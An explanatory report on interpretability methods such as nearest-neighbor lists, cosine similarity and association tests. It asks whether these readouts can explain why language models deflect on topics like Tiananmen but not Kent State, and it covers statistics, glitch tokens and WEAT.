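# Can nearest-neighbor and lens readouts explain why a language model treats a topic differently?

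## The question and the parts of a model it concerns

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on text. A model may answer plainly on one topic and refuse, hedge or slant its answer on another that looks similar. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested nine models whose weights anyone can download. Some questions concerned Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops crushed pro-democracy protests in June 1989, and others, built the same way, concerned Kent State University, where Ohio national guardsmen shot four students dead in 1970. The models described Kent State neutrally, but several refused to answer about Tiananmen, changed the subject or gave the Chinese government's version, especially when the question was in Chinese.

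A topic contrast is the measured difference in a model's behavior between prompts on one topic and matched prompts on another. To explain one, people often look at the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. In this report, readouts are methods that use little compute to turn those numbers into words or scores, without changing the model's computation. A readout on the Tiananmen question might return words like "sensitive" or "forbidden". Whether those words can explain the deflection depends on what the numbers are and what the model does with them.

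### Tokens, layers and scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary can be large, even in small models. The small multilingual models that Jin and Harrasse describe in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* have vocabularies of 119,547 entries. The embedding, a matrix with one row per entry, turns each token into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A token's embedding vector is the same in every sentence, so "square" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about Beijing or geometry.

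Context enters in the layers, of which a typical model has a few dozen. Each layer does two things at every token position. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector that was already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

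The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token position. By the middle layers, the activation at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a second matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose only three tokens could start an answer, with logits of 3 for "In", 1 for "The" and 0 for "Sorry". The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent. If some component inside the model adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry", the probability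 of that token rises from 4 to 47 percent, equal to the new probability of "In".

The program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A refusal is a series of these choices, and a readout at one layer and one position covers one step in the computation behind a single choice.

### Cosine similarity and directions

Most readouts compare vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine ignores length, so c = (6, 8), which points the same way as a but is twice as long, has a cosine of 1 with a. The vector d = (−4, 3) is at right angles to a, so their dot product and cosine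 are both 0. Which vector counts as nearest to a depends on the measure, since b is closer than c by ordinary distance (1.4 against 5) but c is closer by cosine.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, which is much closer to zero than is typical in two dimensions. Vectors inside a real model are far from random, so the cosine between two of them is hard to interpret without comparing it with cosines between other vectors from the same model.

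A direction is a vector that researchers treat as representing a concept. They often compute it by averaging the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. If prompts on topic A average (5, 2) and prompts on topic B average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0), which points along the first axis. A new activation of (4, 7) has a value of 4 on that axis, which is closer to A's 5 than to B's 1. Its second number does not affect the comparison.

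The recipe assumes that models represent concepts as directions, which Jin and Harrasse call the linearity hypothesis. It also has a more practical weakness, which is that the subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two groups. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of honesty and formality, which no one can tell apart in a set of texts where the honest ones are also the formal ones. A direction computed from Tiananmen and Kent State prompts would mix the country, the decade, the scale of the killing and any political sensitivity the model represents, so a researcher who labeled it "sensitivity" would be choosing one of several differences.

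### Decodable, used, and responsible for the contrast

Explanations of why a model treats two topics differently tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the topic, or its sensitivity, can be decoded from the model's activations. The second is that the model uses this information, so changing its representation changes what the model does. The third and strongest is that this information is the reason for the difference in treatment.

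Joshi and colleagues sort claims of this kind by computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. They use refusal as their running example.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes the model. They collect a layer's activations on prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, then test whether the activations predict which prompts were refused. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the model may affect both the layer and the output. Decoding a topic is even weaker evidence that the model treats that topic differently. A model must distinguish Tiananmen from Kent State to say anything correct about either, so the topic should be decodable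 even in a model that treats both alike.

At the level of intervention, the researcher changes an activation during a run and measures the output. Pearl's notation for this is do(h := h̃), which means setting the activation h to a chosen value h̃ and letting the rest of the computation run. If the model refuses more or less often than in unmodified runs, intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues draw no further conclusion. Other parts of the model may be able to produce the same effect, so the experiment does not identify a unique refusal mechanism.

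At the counterfactual level, the question is whether a model that refused a prompt would have answered it in that same run if the activation had been different. In Pearl's method, the researcher infers the background conditions of the observed run, changes the activation, and computes the new outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that this requires a structural model of how the variables depend on one another, which standard interventions lack. A language model is arguably such a structural model itself, since it is fully known and anyone can rerun it with the same prompt and the same random choices. That seems sufficient for a claim about the numbers at a given layer, but a claim about "the model's sense that the topic is sensitive" also requires showing which numbers make up that sense.

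The claim that some piece of information explains a topic contrast is counterfactual when it concerns one conversation and interventional when it concerns an average over many prompts. Supporting the interventional claim takes more than a change in the output. For example, an edit that stops a model from refusing anything would remove the contrast and show that the model uses the edited part to refuse, but it would not explain why Tiananmen set off the refusal and Kent State did not. A better test is to remove the suspected information from the Tiananmen runs and check that the model now answers while still refusing unrelated dangerous requests. The next step is to put the same information into the Kent State runs, for instance by copying in activations, and check whether the model deflects.

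Published work often blurs these levels. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models annotate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They found that 47 to 54 percent of the claims were worded more strongly than the method could support, depending on how conventional phrases were coded. Typical examples were "encodes" when the result showed only decodability, and "the circuit" when there may be several. The annotations agreed only moderately with one another, and they covered only wording, so the study is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

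### Measuring the contrast before looking inside

A readout returns words for any prompt, whether or not the model behaves unusually on it, so the difference in behavior has to be established first, without the readout. Comparing matched prompts is already a kind of causal test, since Joshi and colleagues count a controlled change to the prompt as an intervention on the input. If only the topic changes and the behavior changes with it, the topic caused the difference, but the comparison doesn't show how.

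*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) includes three versions of a request for help with a peaceful sit-in against the government's rules on campus speech. One is set in Chongqing and Changsha, one in Boston and Denver, and one in Mapleton and Springdale under an unnamed government. The third version gives researchers a baseline for telling whether a model is unusually reluctant about China or unusually willing about the United States, which comparing the Chinese and American versions alone cannot show.

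Historical events are harder to match because no one can vary them freely. Far more people died in Beijing in 1989 than at Kent State, so a contrast on that pair alone might reflect the death toll. To avoid relying on one pair, Frank used eight topics, each with its own parallel and four tones from neutral to provocative. The design has no Chinese-language parallels, though, so when it compares Chinese answers about Tiananmen with answers about Kent State, the language differs as well as the topic.

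The outcome also has to include more than refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that an Alibaba model described the "Tank Man" photograph from June 1989 as a military parade with an atmosphere of "celebration and unity". A count of refusals would record that as a normal answer. Similarly, under the grading instructions in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a response is a refusal only if it contains no factual information. That suits a filter for complete refusals, but an answer with one true sentence and a page of evasion would not count as a refusal.

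Frank instead had another model score each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points), with 0 for a refusal. Such scores are rough, since on a related task with eight categories, AI graders agreed with human graders only 54 to 57 percent of the time and found about two to three times as much political evasion as the humans did. It is therefore worth paying people to grade a sample of the answers.

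Averages can also hide a contrast between topics. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a model refused 9 of 120 prompts on political topics, or 7.5 percent, but it refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112.

How many pairs are enough? Take an invented case in which a model deflects 24 of 32 prompts on topic A and 1 of 32 matched prompts on topic B. The rates are 75 and 3.1 percent, a contrast of 71.9 percentage points. The textbook error bar for a rate p from n prompts is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). For topic B it runs from −2.9 to 9.2 percent, and a rate cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show with simulated data that this formula understates uncertainty in small samples. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals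 or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson intervals are 58 to 87 percent for topic A and 0.6 to 15.7 percent for topic B. The interval for the contrast runs from the contrast minus √((p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²) to the contrast plus √((u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)²), where p is the observed proportion and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits. This gives a range of about 51 to 84 points, so the contrast is clearly large.

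With eight pairs, the estimate is much less precise, because one changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 points, compared with 3.1 points with 32 pairs. If a model deflects 2 of 8 prompts on topic A and none on topic B, the contrast is 25 points, and the same formulas give a range of −12 to 59 for the true value. In Frank's first screen, which used eight prompts, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 showed a contrast of 88 points, which fell to 9 with 32 prompts, while Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74. Frank attributes these swings to small samples. Some look too large for chance alone, so the choice of the eight prompts, or errors in the service that ran the models, may have contributed.

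Thirty-two prompts can also amount to fewer than 32 independent pieces of evidence, because rewordings of one question tend to draw the same response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore computes its uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. If the 24 deflections in the invented case came from six topics, each worded four ways, the evidence would be closer to 6 of 8 topics against none, and the interval would widen to roughly 28 to 93 points.

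Two simple practices reduce the noise. The first is to compare results question by question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this over comparing averages when evaluating two models, and the same method works for two topics. It helps most when wordings that lead the model to deflect on one topic also tend to do so on the other, so it would add little in the invented case, where the model almost never deflects on topic B. The second is to ask each question several times and average the answers. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

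### Causes outside the weights

A chatbot includes more than a language model. The company that runs it usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. If those instructions tell the model to avoid a topic, deleting them may remove the difference in treatment. Other programs may check the model's output and block it. A readout of the model's activations cannot detect a filter that acts after the model has produced its text.

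In a well-known example from late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer, erased what it had written and displayed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or its testing site for developers. Willison, in a piece with the same title, also places the problem only in the consumer apps.

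OpenAI first said in general terms that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and it fixed the fault. Ars Technica described the tool as a hard-coded filter, but OpenAI did not reply to its questions about the names. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names remained blocked after the fix. Some of the blocks may result from people asking OpenAI to keep their personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people can make such requests, but it does not describe how OpenAI carries them out.

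OpenAI confirmed that a tool had blocked the name, and because the app and the API behaved differently, a filter outside the weights is by far the most likely explanation. Someone who had studied the model's activations for signs of a taboo on "David Mayer" would have missed the cause. With an open model, a researcher can easily check for such a filter by running the weights locally, with no system prompt or filter, and seeing whether the contrast remains. With a closed model, the nearest substitute is the API, but this is a weaker test because the company may serve a different version of the model there or add filters of its own. Frank suspected such filtering when several Qwen models returned too many errors through an API to be usable.

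### The run and the training

Even a full account of what happens in one run doesn't explain why training produced a model that works this way. Within the run, the cause of a refusal might be an activation that raises the score of "Sorry", but something in training gave the model the weights that compute that activation. The developer may have trained the model on examples of refusals about Tiananmen, or the model may have learned from Chinese web pages where evasive phrases follow the name, or from the outputs of an older model that already deflected. All three histories could leave the same pattern in the activations, and no readout of the finished model can identify the training data responsible.

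Tracing a difference to training takes evidence about the training, such as the data itself, copies of the model saved before and after each stage, or a second training run with some of the data left out. Saved copies are the easiest to use, but they narrow the cause only to a stage, not to particular documents. Without such evidence, statements about training are guesses. Frank measured a contrast of 38 points in Amazon's Nova, the only strong contrast in a model from outside China, and suggested that it might reflect Nova's training data. Frank's screen recorded only what the model wrote, so it can't confirm or rule out that explanation.

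## Nearest neighbors of a topic's vectors

The simplest readout lists the vectors closest to the topic's vector. Suppose a model deflects questions about Tiananmen, and the nearest neighbors of its vector for "Tiananmen" include "banned" and "censored", while those of "Kent" are other towns. The first list suggests a reason for the deflection, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the investigator made the list and what lists the same method gives for other vectors.

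### Making a neighbor list

The investigator picks a vector, a set of candidates and a measure of similarity, then compares the vector with every candidate and keeps the k closest, often ten. Each of these choices can change the list of neighbors.

A token has two fixed vectors, its input embedding and its row of the unembedding. Neighbors in the input embedding are tokens that give the first layer similar inputs. Neighbors in the unembedding are tokens whose logits tend to rise and fall together. Some models use one matrix for both, but in others the two lists of neighbors can differ. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) computed the cosines among the same 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes from one family. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate matrices, the unembedding cosines agreed closely with those of the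 other sizes, but the input cosines did not.

An activation depends on the prompt, unlike these fixed vectors. It is most naturally compared with activations from other prompts at the same layer and position, so its list of neighbors is a list of prompts, limited to those the investigator thought to include. Comparing an activation with the unembedding rows instead gives the logit lens, discussed in its own section below.

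Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbors differently unless every vector has length 1. In that case, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine), so both produce the same list, as Bouhsine (2026) notes in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*. The dot product favors long vectors, but there is a case for using it with unembedding rows because the model computes its logits as dot products with those rows.

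Most topics have no single vector to start from. "Kent State" is at least two tokens, and the vector for "Kent" also represents the English county. A tokenizer may split "Tiananmen" into fragments that mean nothing alone. Researchers often average the fragments, as Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did in *All Bark and No Bite*, but the model never computes that average. It combines the tokens through attention, so the activation at the last token of the name is a better candidate. That activation changes with the sentence, however. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that in GPT-2 and two other models of the time, a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's activations across sentences.

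### Lists that change between training runs

Much of what researchers know about the reliability of neighbor lists comes from older programs that learn one vector per word. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) define a word's stability as the percentage overlap between its ten nearest neighbors in two sets of vectors. They trained one such program, word2vec, three times on arts articles from the New York Times, changing only the random starting values, and compared the nearest neighbors of "international". The three pairs of lists shared four, three and five words, an average of four out of ten, or 40 percent stability. Only "metropolitan" and "national" were in all three lists.

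Across about 2,500 words, average stability was 30 percent for nouns and 47 percent for numerals, although many of those comparisons were between different datasets or programs. GloVe, which learns its vectors from a table of how often words occur together, was more stable than word2vec.

A word's nearest neighbors also depend on which documents the model is trained on. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) randomly resampled their collections, so that some documents dropped out and others appeared more than once, and trained 50 models for each setting. In rulings of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the neighbors of "pregnancy" included "viability" and "abortion" in one run and "incarceration" and "visit" in another. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have drawn a confident conclusion about how the judges think.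 The paper prints seven of the lists, and no word appears in all seven. Shuffling the order of the documents had little effect by comparison.

Antoniak and Mimno advise averaging over resampled collections, and said in their talk on the paper that about 20 are needed. This can still miss some uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that a rare word used the same way in many documents will look steady under resampling even if the model fits it badly.

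Part of this problem disappears for a single finished language model, because its weights are fixed and the same vector, candidates and measure always return the same list. Anyone asking why that model deflects can work with the vectors it has. Even if a neighbor is there by an accident of training, the accident is part of the model and might affect its answers. But the instability still makes one model's list weak evidence about the texts it learned from, the next version, or what training on such texts usually produces, and retraining a large model 20 times to check is impractical.

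Comparing related models is an easier substitute. Lee and colleagues found that the cosines between token vectors in a Llama 3 base model correlated almost perfectly with those in its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. Developers usually teach refusals in that later training. If only the tuned model treats a topic differently, the neighbors of the topic's token vectors are unlikely to be the cause, because they were probably much the same in the base model. However, the correlation covers thousands of tokens, so it could stay close to 1 even if the vectors of a few tokens changed.

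### What cosine measures in a transformer

Cosines between activations can also be high for almost any pair of texts. Ethayarajh took pairs of random words in random sentences and averaged their cosines. If the activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy. Because of it, a cosine of 0.95 between two prompts about censorship may be lower than the cosine between either prompt and a recipe. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the same layer's average for random pairs from the measured cosine.

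Timkey and van Schijndel traced the effect to a few entries in the vector. A cosine is a sum with one term per entry, so they could calculate how much each of GPT-2's 768 entries contributed. In the last layer, the average cosine between random tokens was 0.885, and three entries accounted for 97 percent of it. In XLNet, another model of the period, a single entry accounted for more than 99 percent of the average in two layers.

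The vectors x = (100, 3, 0), y = (100, 0, 3) and z = (100, −3, 0) show the effect of such an entry. The cosine of x with y is 0.999 and with z 0.998, so both point in almost the same direction as x. Without the first entry, y is at right angles to x (cosine 0) and z points the opposite way (cosine −1).

The dominant entries in real models vary, so they affect which pairs are most similar. If they were constant, they would raise all cosines without changing their order much. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three entries from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines accounted for only 23 percent of the variance in the old ones. Setting those entries to zero during a run barely changed GPT-2's predictions. The entries responded largely to punctuation and to a token's position in the text. A neighbor list from that layer would therefore mainly reflect entries that have little effect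 on what the model writes next.

The correction is simple. For each entry, subtract its mean over a large sample of activations and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardizing the vectors gives every entry the same spread, so none can dominate the cosine. In nearly all layers of the four models tested, cosines between standardized vectors agreed better with human judgments of word similarity than cosines between the original vectors did. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries varied too much. However, standardizing also gives an entry that the model hardly uses the same weight as one it depends on.

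Recent work on newer models has looked mostly at token vectors, which were not the vectors most distorted by dominant entries. In GPT-2's input embedding, removing those entries changed almost nothing. Lee and colleagues still found that neighborhoods vary in quality. They took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbors and counted the independent directions needed to capture 95 percent of their spread. In the medium-sized GPT-2, "police" had a low count of 577, and its neighbors were "cops", "Officers" and "NYPD". The fragment "acial" had a count of 626, with neighbors such as "racial", "acebook" and "aces". Random vectors averaged 605, and tokens with lower counts generally had neighbors related in meaning.

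Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token as the distance grows. In all four models they tested, the counts around many tokens grew in ways that a smooth surface would not allow. Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so the irregularities must come from training. One topic's ten nearest neighbors may therefore be much more tightly clustered than another's, and printing the cosines next to the words would show this.

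None of this establishes how distorted a current model's activations are. An investigator can measure this by running a few thousand ordinary sentences through the model and averaging the cosines at the layer in question, entry by entry.

### Same predictions, different neighbors

Even when cosine similarity is well behaved, a vector's nearest neighbors may not reflect what the model does. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove this for a simple kind of recommender system in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The system learns a vector for each user and item, and predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors.

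Multiply the second entry of every user vector by 10 and divide the second entry of every item vector by 10. The two changes cancel in each dot product, so every prediction stays the same. The cosines between items do not, as this invented case with one user and two items shows:

| Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 3) | 5 and −1 | 0 |
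| (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | (2, 30) | 5 and −1 | 0.98 |
| (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | (20, 3) | 5 and −1 | −0.98 |

The items are unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite, in three systems that make the same recommendations.

If training penalizes large numbers in the product of the user and item matrices, all versions score equally well and the cosines are arbitrary. In one special case, a permitted rescaling makes every item similar only to itself. If training instead penalizes large numbers in each matrix separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't change the cosines. Steck and colleagues consider it an open question whether the cosines in that solution are the best guide to meaning.

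Bouhsine replies that the training causes the problem, not the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the vectors can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because that would change their lengths. This requires a sufficiently varied set of items. The two item vectors in the table, scaled to length 1, could still be stretched along one axis and shrunk along the other without changing their lengths. Normalizing after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles.

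The proof covers linear systems of this type. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse trouble in deep networks but do not derive it. The argument does apply exactly to one part of a language model. Most current models divide the final vector by its overall size before the unembedding, then multiply each entry by a learned number, the gain. In a model with separate input and output matrices, doubling one gain and halving the matching entry in every unembedding row leaves all logits unchanged but alters the cosines between rows. Two copies of a model could therefore answer every prompt identically but have different neighbors for "Tiananmen" in the unembedding. The same deflection can occur with either list, so the list alone cannot explain it. An investigator who multiplies the gains into the unembedding first may also get a different list from one who doesn't.

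The argument doesn't carry over exactly to activations in the middle of the model, because each layer there also divides its input by the input's overall size. Stretching one entry changes that size and so affects all the other entries.

### Themes in random lists

People are good at finding a theme in any ten words, so a topic's neighbor list needs to be compared with lists for random vectors, which have no reason to share a theme. As a rough baseline, the ten GPT-2-large tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with a random vector are usually a jumble. But by one informal estimate, perhaps a fifth of such lists seem to have a theme. In one, many of the tokens were third-person singular verbs. In a space with so many dimensions, two tokens' closeness to the same vector is weak evidence that they are close to each other. In one jumbled list, "female" and "alt" had a cosine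 similarity of only 0.06.

If a fifth of random lists seem meaningful, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent among five lists and 99 percent among 20. This is a serious risk for anyone who computes a direction from two groups of prompts and reads its neighbors at every layer. A fair test is to mix the real lists with lists from random vectors and from directions computed after shuffling the prompts between the groups, then ask someone who doesn't know which is which to pick out the ones about censorship.

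### Glitch tokens

The most successful use of this kind of geometry began with an unexpected discovery. In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI's GPT-3 models behaved strangely when given certain tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat one, a model might produce an unrelated word or reply that the user was not authorized to access the information, which made the token look taboo.

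Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains how they found these tokens. They were grouping the vocabularies of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model that uses the same tokens, into clusters and listing the tokens nearest to each cluster's center. The same odd strings kept appearing near the centers of unrelated clusters. They guessed that these tokens lay near the centroid, the average of all the token vectors. This was true in GPT-J, where "SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from the centroid, compared with an average of 1.00 for all tokens. It was also true in the smallest GPT-2, but in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens were among the farthest from the centroid.

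They also tested whether models could repeat the odd tokens. After three examples of a string being repeated, GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 odd tokens but all 100 ordinary words. The largest GPT-2 repeated 43 of the 85, which led them to suspect that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat.

GPT-3 often answered with the fragment "newcom", and in the models whose vectors were public, the researchers found many odd tokens among its neighbors. This seemed significant until they listed the neighbors of other tokens and found the same for almost all of them. High-dimensional data often contains a few points that are close to nearly everything, an effect known as hubness. Such points can turn up in the neighbor list of any topic.

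Another researcher then proposed a mechanism. If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be the highest. A program that always picks the top-scoring token would never write it. To test whether the odd tokens' vectors were such averages, the researcher drew 3 million random directions and recorded which GPT-J token had the highest dot product with each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 (1 percent) never came first, including 85 of the 133 oddest (64 percent). In a control with random token vectors, every token came first at least 16 times.

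This supports the idea only in part. The other 48 odd tokens came first at least once, so they are not inside the cloud. Most of the 510 were not odd tokens, and many were ordinary digits, letters and punctuation marks. The proof also assumes that the model uses the same matrix for input and output and that nothing else affects the logits, whereas GPT-J has separate matrices and adds a constant to each logit.

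*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives the better explanation. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens rarely or never occur in training. In a model with separate input and output matrices, training barely changes the input vector of such a token, which stays near its small starting value or shrinks toward zero. In the output matrix, training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in a similar direction, away from the model's typical output. Land and Bartolo therefore detect these tokens by the length of the input vector and by the cosine distance between a token's output vector and the average for tokens known to be unused.

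Land and Bartolo then tested the indicators on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The scores closely followed how often each token had occurred in training, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also helped predict which tokens the model would fail to repeat. When prompted to repeat each of the 49,575 tokens that could be tested, the model failed on 191, giving the right token a probability below 1 percent. Testing only the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious vectors caught 175 of these failures.

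Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. GPT-J and GPT-2 have the same tokens but different training data. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary was built from the same data it was trained on, had 10 confirmed failures among 993 candidates, while GPT-J had 200 among 999.

The geometry was useful here because it led to testable predictions about which strings a model could not repeat and how often they had occurred in training. Distance from the centroid was a clue in some models, but the pattern was reversed in another. The case also suggests a rival explanation to rule out when comparing topics. If a model gives strange answers about an obscure person or event, the cause may be a token in the name that the model hardly ever saw in training, rather than the topic's sensitivity.

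### Controversial topics in GPT-2

In a small, informal study, an independent researcher used these methods to test whether GPT-2 represents politically controversial topics differently from other topics, a question much like the one about Tiananmen. The researcher wrote 20 prompts, such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", and compared the activations at the last token. Five prompts were on politically controversial topics, five on morally controversial ones, five on abstract neutral ones, and five on concrete neutral ones.

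The raw cosines were too high for every pair to be useful, as expected from Ethayarajh's results. After the researcher subtracted the mean of all the prompts, groups appeared in the last layer, but they did not match how controversial the topics were. The main division seemed to be between abstract, social topics and concrete, physical ones. The model's most likely next words did not differ between the groups.

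The study is good evidence that a plausible explanation of neighbors can be wrong, since someone who had compared only "Socialism" with a neutral object might have mistaken a division between abstract and concrete topics for one between controversial and neutral topics. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-2 has no representation of controversy. A table of cosines mainly shows the largest differences between prompts, so a smaller one could go unnoticed. The study also had only five prompts per group, and they differed in length, mostly between three and five tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2's last layer, a few entries, some sensitive to position, still dominate after subtracting the mean. Standardizing the activations and matching the prompts for length would show whether the grouping remains.

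The study also had no difference in treatment to explain, because this GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse or hedge, and its predictions did not distinguish the topics. The researcher speculates that later training may create a controversy direction that the original model lacks. Testing this would require comparing a model that hedges with a copy saved before it learned to hedge.

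## Association tests and their instability

In an association test, the investigator picks a theme in advance instead of looking for one afterward in a list of the words closest to a topic. They might list words about censorship and words about openness, then measure whether one topic's vectors are closer to the censorship words than another topic's are. The result is a single number with a p-value, which looks like firmer evidence that a model associates Tiananmen with censorship than a neighbor list does. Most research on these tests concerns gender and race in word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, but the arithmetic is the same for topics.

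### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known version is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). It compares two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, using two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association score of a target word w is its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

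s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size, d, is the gap between the two target sets, measured in standard deviations:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

In this invented example, X contains two places known for protests in China, and Y contains two known for protests in the United States. A contains the words "banned" and "censored", and B contains "open" and "public". The middle columns give the cosines.

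| Target word | banned | censored | open | public | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiananmen (X) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lhasa (X) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Selma (Y) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Kent (Y) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.02 |

The mean score is 0.08 for X and 0 for Y. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.045, so d = 0.08/0.045, or 1.79.

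The p-value comes from a permutation test, which divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger than the real one. Four words can be divided in six ways, and none gives a larger gap than the real division, so the formula gives p = 0. Researchers usually count the real division too, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. The lowest possible p-value is then 1/20 with three words per set and 1/70 with four, so a topic with fewer than four names can't have a p-value below 0.05.

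The test keeps the attribute words fixed, so the p-value doesn't show whether a different list of censorship words would produce the same result. (The paper's prose describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets.)

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from studies that used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In the original experiment, people sorted faster when flowers and pleasant words shared a key than when insects and pleasant words did, with an effect size (d) of 1.35. The same comparison in the vectors had an effect size of 1.50. All ten WEATs showed effects in the expected direction, with d between 1.06 and 1.81. The largest effect was the association of men's names with career words and women's names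 with family words. In three tests, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were.

In a related calculation across 50 occupations, the association between the vectors for an occupation's name and for female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women.

Caliskan and colleagues concluded that ordinary text contains recoverable traces of human biases and that programs trained on it absorb them. They warned that software for screening résumés might act on such stereotypes, but did not test any such software. They also noted that their p-values and effect sizes don't mean what they do in psychology, because their subjects were words rather than people.

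### Large effects from small differences

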